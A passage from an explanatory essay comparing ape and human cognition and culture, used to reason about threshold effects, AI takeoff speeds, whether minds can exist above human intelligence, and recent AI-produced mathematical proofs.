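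The researchers gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using tools. Children and chimpanzees were right about 68% of the time on these, and orangutans about 59%. Chimpanzees were better than the children at using a stick to reach a reward. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what someone was trying to do. The children scored about 74% on these, and the apes between 33% and 36%.

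The comparison favoured the children in some ways. The experimenter was always human, so only the apes had to read the intentions of another species, and each child had a parent in the room. The physical tasks may also have been too crude to reveal differences in capacity. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to the apes'. If the tests barely separate monkeys from apes, similar scores for toddlers and chimpanzees don't show that their brains are equally powerful.

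Age also matters, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. In 2014 Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared young children with young chimpanzees and bonobos. At two, the children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks, but by four the children were ahead on those too. This result fits both explanations, since the children's brains could have gained capacity or the children could have learned from adults.

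Social skill may depend on capacity. *Reading wild minds* compares how well seven primate species anticipated a human opponent in simple games. Species with larger brains did so in more sophisticated ways, but species that live in larger groups did not. Social learning may also drive the evolution of capacity. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems in zoos better than the more solitary Bornean species. They suggest that a species with more chances to learn from others also evolves to learn better alone. If so, culture could have driven the increase in capacity, and the two explanations would describe different parts of one process.

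### Whether apes have cumulative culture

Dean and colleagues designed their puzzle box to find out why knowledge accumulates in human groups but not, as far as anyone has clearly shown, in other species. They counted 23 cases of teaching among the children, such as telling another child which button to push, and 215 cases in which a child gave away a sticker. They saw no teaching or voluntary gifts among the chimpanzees and capuchins. All 15 children who reached the last stage had help from others through teaching, gifts or actions to copy, while seven of the eight who never solved the first stage had none. Chimpanzees improved little even when they could watch a trained chimpanzee solve all three stages.

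However, in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues later gave the box to children without social support and showed that children could reach the last stage alone. So the box doesn't require accumulated knowledge beyond what one child could discover. By this standard, the bumblebees that learned to open a two-step box passed a stricter test, because no untrained bee ever opened it.

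The rewards may also have affected how generous the children were. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner asks whether children working for candy would have been so easy-going. She also doubts the results show that cumulative culture is completely absent in chimpanzees, which can imitate and sometimes help one another.

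Apes may be reluctant to change methods rather than unable to. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes chimpanzees that learned a laborious way to get a token out of a box, then watched another chimpanzee use a better one. Few switched while the old method still worked, but most did after the experimenters made it much less efficient. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on 167 American children aged three to five, most of whom switched to the better method.

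Wild chimpanzees in some places crack nuts or extract honey with techniques that chimpanzees elsewhere lack. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argues that such techniques built up over generations. He may be right, but *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that researchers have inferred this history from differences between sites rather than observed it. Behavior may also improve as it is passed on, without any special mental ability. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* describes chains of baboons in which each animal copied patterns from the one before, and the patterns became more orderly as they were passed on.

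### Why much of the lead may belong to societies

Human societies can differ enormously from ape societies even if human brains differ only modestly from ape brains. A chimpanzee can learn from its own group and a few newcomers, while a person can also learn from strangers and from books written centuries ago. Any small advantage in learning or teaching can also grow, because it adds to what the next generation starts with.

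Some abilities that seem built into the human brain are inventions. The Pirahã of the Amazon have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues found that Pirahã speakers could match a row of objects exactly while they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were. Their brains are the same as anyone else's, but they lack number words, which most of us use as a memory aid that other people invented long ago.

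The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy hold a strong version of this idea. They imagine a child who grows up alone on a desert island, and they suggest that the child's mental skills would not differ much from those of other great apes. Penn and colleagues disagree because they think the new ability is more fundamental than language or culture.

Researchers gave a bonobo and a child similar language training from the age of three months, then tested them for nine months from the age of two. The child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units (words or parts of words). The bonobo's stayed at 1.15, though it understood much longer sentences than it produced. The study compared only one pair, and a bonobo's body may be less suited to producing language, even with a keyboard of symbols. Still, similar teaching produced very different results, so culture alone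 can't explain the gap. Something about the human brain lets people learn far more from their society.

### Observations that could settle it

The best test of whether humans have a new ability or just more capacity would compare apes and young children who can hold the same number of items in a simple memory task. Experimenters would teach both groups a rule such as ABBA and test them on new symbols. If the groups learned at similar rates, capacity would be enough to explain the difference between apes and humans. If the children learned the rule and the apes never did, the children would have some ability beyond capacity. Part of the evidence already exists, since children's working memory predicted how often they produced nested orders in the bracket task, but nobody has yet matched children and apes in this way.

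Brain injuries offer a second test. If damage to a circuit with no counterpart in apes left a patient unable to compare relations but with a normal memory span and speed of learning, that would be strong evidence for a new ability. The case for a separate ability would be weaker if relational reasoning always declined along with general capacity.

Another approach, which Wasserman (2008) proposes in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, is to give animals the experiences that lead children to relational thought, once researchers know what those are. If apes with that upbringing could use "same" in entirely new tasks, Penn and colleagues would be wrong about what ape brains can do.

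Experimenters could test the cultural explanation by comparing how fast apes and very young children learn when nobody shows them anything. If culture explains most of the gap, the two should learn at about the same speed alone, and the children should learn faster only when they have someone to learn from. Children learned the odd-one-out rule in a tenth of the trials that chimpanzees needed, but this doesn't clearly count against the cultural explanation, because the children were at least three years old and had already learned a great deal from other people.

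## How a smooth increase can produce a sudden difference in results

Human brains may differ from ape brains only in having more capacity, yet human societies, unlike ape societies, have transformed the planet. A modest advantage can produce such a large difference in results when a task has many steps that must all go right, or when each gain helps produce the next.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it. The chance of completing the task is p^n. A person or machine will complete the task half the time when p^n = 0.5, so the task length at which this happens is n = ln(0.5) / ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm.

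| Success at each step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

The chance of completing all 100 steps stays below 1% until each step succeeds about 95.5% of the time. It reaches 10% when the success rate per step is 97.7%, and 90% when that rate is 99.9%. A learner whose success rate per step rose steadily from 50% would therefore seem to make no progress for most of that time and then master the task almost at once.

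As with the animal tests, the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Each row of the table has a tenth of the errors of the row above, and the length rises about tenfold. A graph of length against accuracy rises steeply near 100%, but a graph of length against the number of steps per error is nearly a straight line. The change in what the learner can finish is still real, because a 100-step job goes from hopeless to routine.

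The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that they are independent, and that nobody can undo a mistake, but real tasks often don't meet these conditions. Suppose a worker makes no mistakes on half of all days and succeeds at 98% of steps on the others. The average is still 99% per step, but the chance of finishing 100 steps in a day is 57% instead of 37%, because the mistakes are concentrated on the bad days. Checking helps even more. If a worker with a 99% success rate catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the effective rate rises to 99.9% and the chance of finishing rises to 90%. Fatigue lowers the chance of finishing by making later steps less reliable.

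### Long tasks in language models

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the formula describes language models, using a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the researchers gave the model one of the words, and it had to look up its number and add that to a running total.

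They tried seven models from two families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out their working, even the best one got through 15 turns without an error less than half the time. If it had stayed 99% accurate on every turn, it would have had about an even chance of getting through 69. Its accuracy must have averaged no more than about 95.5% per turn, so it was getting worse as the task went on. Larger models lasted for more turns, but most of the smaller ones did just as well on the first, so testing only one turn would have missed most of the difference between them.

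To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the models' record of their own earlier answers. Some models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when the record was entirely correct, so its length alone lowered their accuracy. The models also made more mistakes as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and another error is a likely continuation of a text full of errors. Training the models to reason before answering solved this problem, but making them larger did not. The effect matters mainly in tasks where a model can recover from mistakes, because further errors make no difference if the first one ruins the whole task.

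The researchers also measured how many numbers leading models of 2025 could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 added 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula holds, GPT-5 made a mistake on about one step in 9,800 and Claude on about one in 1,900, which means their accuracies per step were about 99.99% and 99.95%. Most tests could not detect a difference that small, but it let GPT-5 add about five times as many numbers as Claude.

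Short tests can make progress seem to stall. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, its scores on short tests hardly change, but the length of task it can complete half the time doubles twice, from 69 steps to 277.

Small gains in accuracy don't explain all the results, however. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, the version that reasons first, completed more than 100. R1 writes down intermediate results and can refer back to them, which gives it a kind of memory that V3 lacked. This difference is closer to a discrete change in architecture than to a slight improvement in accuracy at each step. The single-turn task may also not be a true chain of steps, since a model can add the numbers in any order and could work on several parts of the sum at once.

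### Feedback

Feedback can also turn a small difference into a huge one. Suppose each unit of knowledge leads people to discover k more units on average, and each of those leads to k more in turn. Counting the first unit, the total is 1 + k + k² + k³ + …, which equals 1 / (1 − k) if k is less than 1. The total is 2 units when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the total grows without limit.

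This is a threshold effect, but crossing the threshold may not feel sudden at the time. Suppose k is 0.99 in one society and 1.01 in another. After ten rounds of discovery, counting the original unit as the first, their totals are 9.6 and 10.5, a difference a historian could hardly detect. After 1,000 rounds, the totals are 100 and about 2.1 million. In practice k would not stay constant for that long, because easy discoveries run out and new tools make others easier.

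The same formula describes how long a skill survives when each person teaches it to one other person. Richard Ngo points out in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length of the chain, from 10 people to 20. A skill that lasts longer gives people more time to improve it or combine it with something else, which is how cumulative culture grows.

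*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulated this process. Each group began with two of ten possible basic skills. Over 5,000 events, the group could invent another basic skill, combine two skills, modify one or lose one. Lewis and Laland varied how often each kind of event happened, and assumed that more accurate copying led to a lower rate of loss. Small changes in accuracy were enough to start cumulative culture, while the rate at which groups invented skills from scratch hardly mattered.

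Some of this threshold is built into the simulation. The group's stock of skills shrinks if losses make up 55% of events, but if they make up 45%, the group gains a net one skill per ten events, or roughly 500 skills over 5,000 events. The model also assumes that brain architecture stays much the same, so it shows only that culture could have taken off without a new kind of brain.

Some experiments support the role of copying. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews laboratory studies in which people passed on designs for objects such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. Designs were more likely to improve from one "generation" to the next when people could teach or talk. These studies show that better copying helps, but they don't show that a small improvement in copying makes culture take off.

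A commenter on Ngo's post raised a good objection. Some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to copy than others, such as building a house. As a species slowly became better at copying, its skills would cross the threshold one at a time, so its culture as a whole might grow quite smoothly. Ngo agreed that his argument was not conclusive, but replied that accurate copying probably matters more when some skills depend on others.

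Culture may also have changed the brain. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) simulated 50 groups of animals in which a bigger brain was harder to maintain but could hold more useful knowledge. In most runs the animals kept learning mainly by themselves. Under a narrow range of conditions, knowledge made bigger brains more advantageous, and bigger brains could store still more knowledge, until the animals depended almost entirely on learning from others. The range was wider when the animals started out as social learners, although even then learning alone worked better at first, because there was little knowledge worth copying. If something similar happened to our ancestors, their larger brains were partly a result of culture as well as a cause of it.

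The feedback formula also applies to AI that helps improve AI. Here k is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces by making the AI a better researcher. If k is 0.5, the AI's help doubles what human researchers would achieve alone. If k is above 1, progress continues even without human researchers, until a shortage of chips or ideas brings k back down. The speed of progress also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. With k at 1.01 and a year per round, the yearly improvement would take about 70 years to double. Only measurements of actual AI research can show how large k is now.

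Accuracy per step and k can both rise smoothly while the design of a mind stays the same. A sudden difference in results therefore doesn't require a new design, although a new design may have raised accuracy or k in a particular case.

### The threshold between chimpanzees and humans

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that AI may improve suddenly when it crosses a threshold. Their first example is nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits an atom and releases more neutrons. If each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out. Adding a little uranium can raise that average to slightly more than one, and the reaction then grows exponentially, though the physics of each collision is the same.

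Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened to our ancestors. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra module for engineering. The wiring differs somewhat, but the most obvious difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans have been to the moon and chimpanzees have not. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI can probably cross such a threshold too, but they don't claim to know where it is. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or AI might need a new architecture and a decade of research. AI might also lack just one thing, such as good long-term memory, and improve abruptly when somebody supplies it.

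The argument shows that a modest difference in brains can lead to a huge difference in effects. It is weaker evidence that bigger brains produced those effects suddenly, because cities and rockets came long after brains like ours evolved. Cultural feedback explains that delay better than a threshold in the brain alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give a figure that counts somewhat against their argument. By an unofficial estimate, GPT-4 was about a thousand times larger than GPT-2, released four years earlier. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains, so this is equivalent to five or six such enlargements. The models improved a great deal, but no single enlargement produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and us. This shows that enlarging a mind three or four times is not usually enough to produce such a gap, though it doesn't rule out a threshold further on,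 and a network's parameters may not be comparable to brain tissue.

The argument also fits poorly with Urban's version of the ant comparison. If humans surpassed chimpanzees by having a larger brain of the same design, an AI could surpass humans in the same way. It could have enormous effects on the world even if people could follow any single step of its reasoning. Urban instead describes a machine that we couldn't understand no matter how much we were taught.

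Yudkowsky and Soares concede that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to their main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. That conclusion requires only that AI keeps getting better, quickly or slowly, until it surpasses us. Thresholds matter to them because, if a jump is possible, people who wait until AI is slightly better than humans at everything may have very little time left to act.

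### What evolution was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential reply to the chimpanzee argument in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, which Ngo quotes at length. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build up culture. Human intelligence is extremely useful to large groups over many generations, but natural selection acts mostly on individuals and through immediate benefits. A quantity that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly when something else changes. But AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

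Rohin, one of Ngo's commenters, illustrates this with a student who wants to be a great physicist. After years of physics, the student needs abstract algebra for a research problem and learns it very fast. A graph of the student's algebra ability shows a sudden jump, but a graph of their physics ability, which was the goal, does not.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this online. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but not even 10% of our impact on the environment. He takes this as evidence about minds in general, whatever evolution was selecting for. He argued that some small changes to a chimpanzee-like mind must greatly widen what it can do, and that engineers could come across similar changes. He accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim for general ability.

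Yudkowsky is right that evolution found one such change, but that doesn't show that every route to a general mind includes a jump. Engineers who reward small gains in usefulness might find a smoother path than evolution did. Ngo asks whether chimpanzees lack culture because evolution never selected for it, or because culture is little use until a species is already clever in other ways. He gives the first explanation a 45% chance of being the most important one and the second 40%, and calls these very rough estimates. If the second is right, even a breeder who selected chimpanzees for culture would see little benefit for a long time, and then a rapid rise.

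Christiano's reply also depends on AI companies improving the right thing. Ngo notes that researchers can overlook a good idea for years, as they did when the field dismissed neural networks after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. If computing power keeps growing during those years, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone finally tries it. Companies also can't always train a system directly for what they want. They may train it on tasks that are easy to score and hope that other abilities follow, as happened with GPT-3. Those abilities could then jump, as culture did in our ancestors. For example, a company that tracked only single-step accuracy would see a rise from 99% to 99.9% and might not notice that its system could now complete tasks ten times as long.

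So Christiano gives a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the human jump, but his argument implies smooth progress only in whatever developers measure and reward. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### When people fill the gaps

In a discussion with Yudkowsky in late 2021, Ngo gave a different reason to expect few sudden jumps in AI's effects on the world. He argued that people will fill in whatever AI cannot do. An AI that can do nine tenths of a job is still valuable, because a person can do the rest. Early humans had no such help, and Ngo thinks they would have developed more gradually if there had been another intelligent species to learn culture from.

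Suppose an AI can do part of a person's task almost instantly. If the AI does half the work, the person finishes twice as fast. If it does 90%, the person finishes ten times as fast, and if it does 99%, a hundred times as fast. This speed-up grows much more smoothly than the output of a chain in which one missing step makes everything else worthless. But it equals 1 / (1 − the AI's share), the same form as the feedback formula, so the last few percent still bring the largest gains.

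Smooth progress can also have a sudden effect on the whole economy, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues. Suppose the AI-driven part of the economy starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest and doubles every year, while the rest doesn't grow. In the fifth year AI adds 1.6% to total output, which people could easily mistake for ordinary growth, and in the tenth it adds 34%.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that something like gap-filling was part of his view. He expected businesses to add AI to work that remained mostly human, take the profits and attempt nothing more ambitious. AI would therefore have little effect on economic output until it became powerful enough to bypass the human economy. He also argued that complicated systems often have thresholds, and that people imagine AI's future as one smooth curve only because they don't yet know the details. He thought humanity's threshold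 was something like communication or culture, and he expected AI to have "some weird thresholds" of its own.

The general point about thresholds is reasonable, but we can't use it to predict when a threshold will come or how large the jump will be. Yudkowsky is more specific about the economy. He accepts that people will smooth AI's effects as long as they take part in the work, and he expects the jump when they no longer need to. The size of that jump depends partly on how much AI has already changed the economy by then. If businesses are more ambitious than Yudkowsky expects, more of the change will come early.

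Gap-filling also works only where people can supply the missing part in time. A programmer can repair the one function that an AI got wrong, but nobody can step in halfway through a share trade that takes a thousandth of a second. In such work, a system may be useless until it can do every step by itself.

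## Whether another step exists above human intelligence

Higher accuracy or stronger feedback could make an AI far more powerful than people, but a machine that we could never understand, like the one Urban describes, would probably need an architecture another step above ours. The main argument against such a step is that human minds are universal, which means they can learn or explain anything that can be learned or explained, given enough time and memory. This argument would apply to machines too, unlike Miles's argument about natural selection.

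### The universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch defends universality in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he compares human thought to number systems. Roman numerals have no ordinary symbol above M, so a million takes a thousand Ms. With ten digits whose value depends on their place, we can write any whole number, so no other notation can write one that this one can't. Deutsch calls this kind of change a "jump to universality", because a small improvement suddenly gives a system unlimited reach. He thinks computers and people both made such a jump.

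The argument goes like this:

1. We can write down any explanation in a finite number of symbols, and a mind that uses the explanation is carrying out a computation, which is a series of simple steps.
2. People can learn any such series. If it is too long to hold in mind, they can write parts of it down, or group many steps into one idea, as a chess player groups a dozen moves into a strategy.
3. No mind can be more general than one that can learn every explanation.
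4. A superintelligence could therefore think faster, remember more and make fewer mistakes than people, but it would differ from them only in degree.

The theory of computation gives good reason to think there is a most general kind of machine. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine, with an endless paper tape, that can do any calculation a person can do by following rules. Nobody has since found a physical device that can compute anything Turing's machine can't. Quantum computers are no exception, though they are faster at some problems.

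The claim that people can learn any series of steps is less secure, because a person can follow steps without understanding them. Someone could in principle work through a superintelligence's program by hand. At one operation a second, a quadrillion operations would take about 32 million years, and afterward the person might have no idea what the superintelligence had been thinking about. So the argument works only if people can always group the steps into ideas small enough to hold in mind, and nobody has proved that they can.

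Deutsch has another reason for thinking that people can understand everything. He argues that if some explanations were beyond us even with computers to help, part of the world would be inexplicable, and that believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural. But an explanation can be natural and still be too hard for a particular mind, as the explanation of the tides is for a limpet.

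Some people accept the whole argument and still think the ant comparison is fair as a measure of power. They say evolution made us only just intelligent enough to build a civilisation, so our memory, speed and attention may be about as poor as a general mind's can be. Most of us also act out of habit most of the time. A machine that could learn only what we can learn, but could keep hundreds of ideas in mind without tiring, might defeat us as easily as we defeat ants. Its effects would be a step above ours even though its architecture was not. The evolutionary part of this case is weak, though the rest doesn't depend on it. Cities came so long after brains like ours that early people may have had more than enough intelligence to build them and lacked only the culture.

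### Objections to universality

Very simple systems can be universal in the formal sense. Rule 110, for example, operates on an endless row of black and white squares, where each square's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that this rule can carry out any computation if the row starts in the right pattern. An ant's brain could presumably do the same if someone rewired it and gave it extra memory, yet ants can't learn algebra. Formal universality therefore can't be what separates us from ants.

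Defenders reply that what matters is what a mind can learn, not what its hardware could do after rewiring. A teacher can show a person, but not an ant, how to carry out a program with pencil and paper. This is a good reply, but it loses the support of the mathematical proof, because Turing's work is about machines and there is no similar theorem about learners. The claim that people can learn anything then rests on nobody having found an idea that people can't learn. This is weak evidence, because nobody could name such an idea even if it existed. We would notice only its effects, perhaps when a machine kept predicting events correctly and nobody could work out how.

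Strictly speaking, no finite mind is universal, because some programs are too long for any brain or notebook. Every physical mind is like the bracket-reading machine with a fixed number of states. The best reply is that a superintelligence would also be finite, so it wouldn't belong to a higher class than ours, and both of us could add external memory. But chimpanzees and ants are finite too, so this reply puts them in our class unless the difference is that people can use external memory, while a chimpanzee gains little from a pencil. If that ability is the step between them and us, we can't tell from the theory of computation whether some other mind could use external memory much better than we do.

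If universality is all or nothing, it must also begin at some threshold. Many adults never master algebra after years of lessons, and very few people could have invented quantum mechanics, so it isn't obvious whether that threshold is at an IQ of 70, 90 or 130. A defender can say that it lies below nearly all of us, at the ability to learn a full language, and that above it people differ only in speed, memory, interest and patience. On that view, the student struggling with algebra just needs more time, but nobody can test this because the student might need longer than a lifetime. If universality instead comes in degrees, some possible mind could have more of it than the cleverest human.

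Before humans existed, a chimpanzee looking at an ant might have concluded that chimpanzees were on the top step. No chimpanzee could actually have made that argument, because it takes language and an idea of what a general mind is. But this difference shows only that we have taken a step that chimpanzees haven't. Deutsch's example suggests how we could be wrong about the next one. A notation that can write every whole number can't write a half until somebody adds fractions, and people who knew only whole numbers wouldn't have noticed that anything was missing. We do have a reason the chimpanzee lacked for thinking we are on the top step, since the theory of computation suggests that there is a most general kind of machine. But that theory covers what a machine can compute, which may not be the same as what a mind can understand.

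### Questions that may be closed to us

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks human minds will never be able to answer some questions. In a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it has no way to form the concepts needed to understand it. Monkeys may be able to understand a theory that rats can't.

McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, and asks how we could come to know that property. Looking inward reveals our experiences but not our brains, and studying brains reveals only cells and signals. Scientists can also propose causes they can't observe, but McGinn thinks any cause proposed to explain observations of brains will be more physical machinery of the same sort. If he is right, we can't discover the property either by looking inward or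 by studying brains.

The claim about hidden causes is the weakest part of the argument. Physicists began with ordinary observations and arrived at curved space and quantum states, which are unlike anything anyone has seen. Daniel Dennett pointed out that monkeys aren't puzzled by what is closed to them, because they can't understand the questions either, whereas we can understand McGinn's question. That is some reason for hope, but a question can be far easier to understand than to answer. A schoolchild can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Even if McGinn is right about us, it doesn't follow that we could build a machine that finds the answer, because the question might be closed to that machine too.

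Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence relies on gaps in ability between existing minds. Other animals lack complex language, and some people lack one particular ability while being normal in most other ways. People with congenital amusia, for example, can't recognise simple tunes. Bostrom infers that human talents depend partly on specialised circuits, and that there may be possible talents that no human has. A machine with a new talent as important as language would be a quality superintelligence.

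Nothing we know rules this out. But amusia shows how well general reasoning can make up for a missing circuit. Somebody who can't recognise a tune can still read the score, measure the pitch of each note, and learn why other people find some combinations harmonious. They would be slow and would miss the pleasure, but they could understand the explanation. If a machine had a talent we lacked, we might be in a similar position. And if Cantlon and Piantadosi are right that human abilities came from more capacity rather than special circuits, Bostrom's comparison with language is much weaker.

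### What a new architecture might be

An AI that could read and edit its own weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, could do something people can't. We can change our habits, but we can't inspect a connection between two of our neurons and set it to a new value. Self-editing would be a difference in kind in how the mind works, and a deeper form of what Barron and colleagues call reflection, but not obviously a difference in kind in what the mind could work out. A fixed program can imitate a self-rewriting one by storing the changing instructions in memory, so self-editing doesn't let a computer compute anything new. The ability is also of little use to an AI that doesn't know what its weights mean, just as a complete wiring diagram of our own brains would make few of us wiser.

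Being able to copy its mind puts an AI ahead of humans only in degree. If one AI learns to diagnose a rare disease, ten thousand copies of it can have the skill by the evening. Medical schools could teach the same skill to as many doctors, but it would take years.

Two copies of an AI could spend a month studying different subjects and then merge what they had learned into one mind. Engineers can already do this crudely by averaging the weights of networks trained from the same starting point. People can combine only what they can tell or show each other. Merging would therefore be a step in architecture, because it lets information pass between minds in a new way, and it might create a new kind of individual in Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's sense. The merged mind could notice connections that two specialists would miss in conversation. But one person who studied both subjects for long enough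 could notice them too, so the difference in what the mind could understand is again probably one of degree.

A far larger working memory is clearly a difference of degree, but it may be the most likely of these changes to put an idea beyond us in practice. A mind that can hold only three items can't find the rule in ABBA, and some patterns may require a mind that can hold 40. People can write all 40 down, but they can attend to only a few at once. Suppose a theory depends on how eight facts out of 50 fit together, and a person can examine one set of eight every ten seconds. There are about 537 million sets, so examining them all would take about 170 years without sleep. Scientists usually avoid this by grouping facts into concepts. If some theories can't be broken up that way, people could learn them in principle but wouldn't live long enough to do it.

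### What people can know about any possible mind

Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans is a step from zero to one, which can happen only once. Chimpanzees have no physics and no technology that builds on earlier inventions. Humans have both, and our physics already predicts the motion of the planets very accurately, so a better physics could only improve on what we have. Vinding thinks that culture produced both over thousands of years, and that early humans had roughly the same potential to learn as we do.

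Vinding also argues that we have concepts that apply to any possible mind, whereas chimpanzees have none that would help them understand human politics. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of understanding anything abstractly. On this view, the distance between two minds matters less than whether the lower one can think abstractly. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam on Matrioshka brains, which are hypothetical computers that surround a star and use its energy. Naam says that he can already calculate the limits on what such a computer could do, and that he knows several of them would have to wait for one another's messages because nothing travels faster than light.

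This is a good argument against the idea that a superintelligence would be completely incomprehensible. An ant doesn't know that people need food or that they can't be in two places at once, whereas we know many facts of this sort about any machine that anyone could build. But we can rarely use such facts to predict what a mind will do next. A beginner who plays the world chess champion knows the rules, the aim and the likely result, but can't predict the champion's moves. And although a step from zero to one can happen only once, other steps of the same sort can follow it, as the first Moon landing followed the first powered flight 66 years later.

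Vinding uses chess to suggest that intelligence may not be able to go far beyond the human level. Magnus Carlsen's record rating is 2,882, and estimates put perfect play at about 3,600, so Carlsen is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner's. But a player 700 rating points behind would still lose badly, and can expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games. Chess may also leave unusually little room for improvement, because its rules never change and the board has only 64 squares.

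### Checking, understanding and finding

AI systems now produce results that people didn't find, so we can begin to test whether people can follow them. The test has to separate checking a result, understanding it and finding it. Anyone who can multiply can check that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but finding those two numbers takes most people a while. It's quicker if you notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Someone who sees this written down can understand it, even if they would never have noticed it themselves. Urban's strong claim is about understanding, so a machine that was better than us only at finding results would not support it.

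In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people can learn a machine's ideas. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that went with particular plans, and kept only those that were both new and teachable. A pattern counted as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones, and as teachable if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and apply it in other positions.

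The researchers then taught these ideas to four leading grandmasters. Each grandmaster looked for the best moves in one set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and then tried a new set. All four did better on the new set, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. The size of the improvement is very uncertain because there were only four players, with a few dozen positions each. We also can't infer what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded those that were hard to teach. But the results suggest that people can learn at least some ideas that machines found first.

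### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics provides harder tests. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language, and a small program called the kernel then checks every step, which makes it possible to check a proof that nobody understands. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel exists in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

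On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced a 166-page paper, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Mathematicians believe the result, largely because the Lean version of the proof passed its computer check. But one of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans" and doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones.

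The paper and the Lean code also contain different arguments. For example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that an estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. To show how such a mismatch can arise in a much simpler case, they gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement, in which x³ − x² − x + 1 was wrongly factored as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, even though the original proof was wrong. So Lean can confirm that a theorem is true without confirming the written proof that people are trying to read. Hansen thinks the Navier–Stokes code does contain a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan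 Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

OpenAI also says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Most mathematicians cannot check the 1,147-page proof because, Hindustan Times reports, OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

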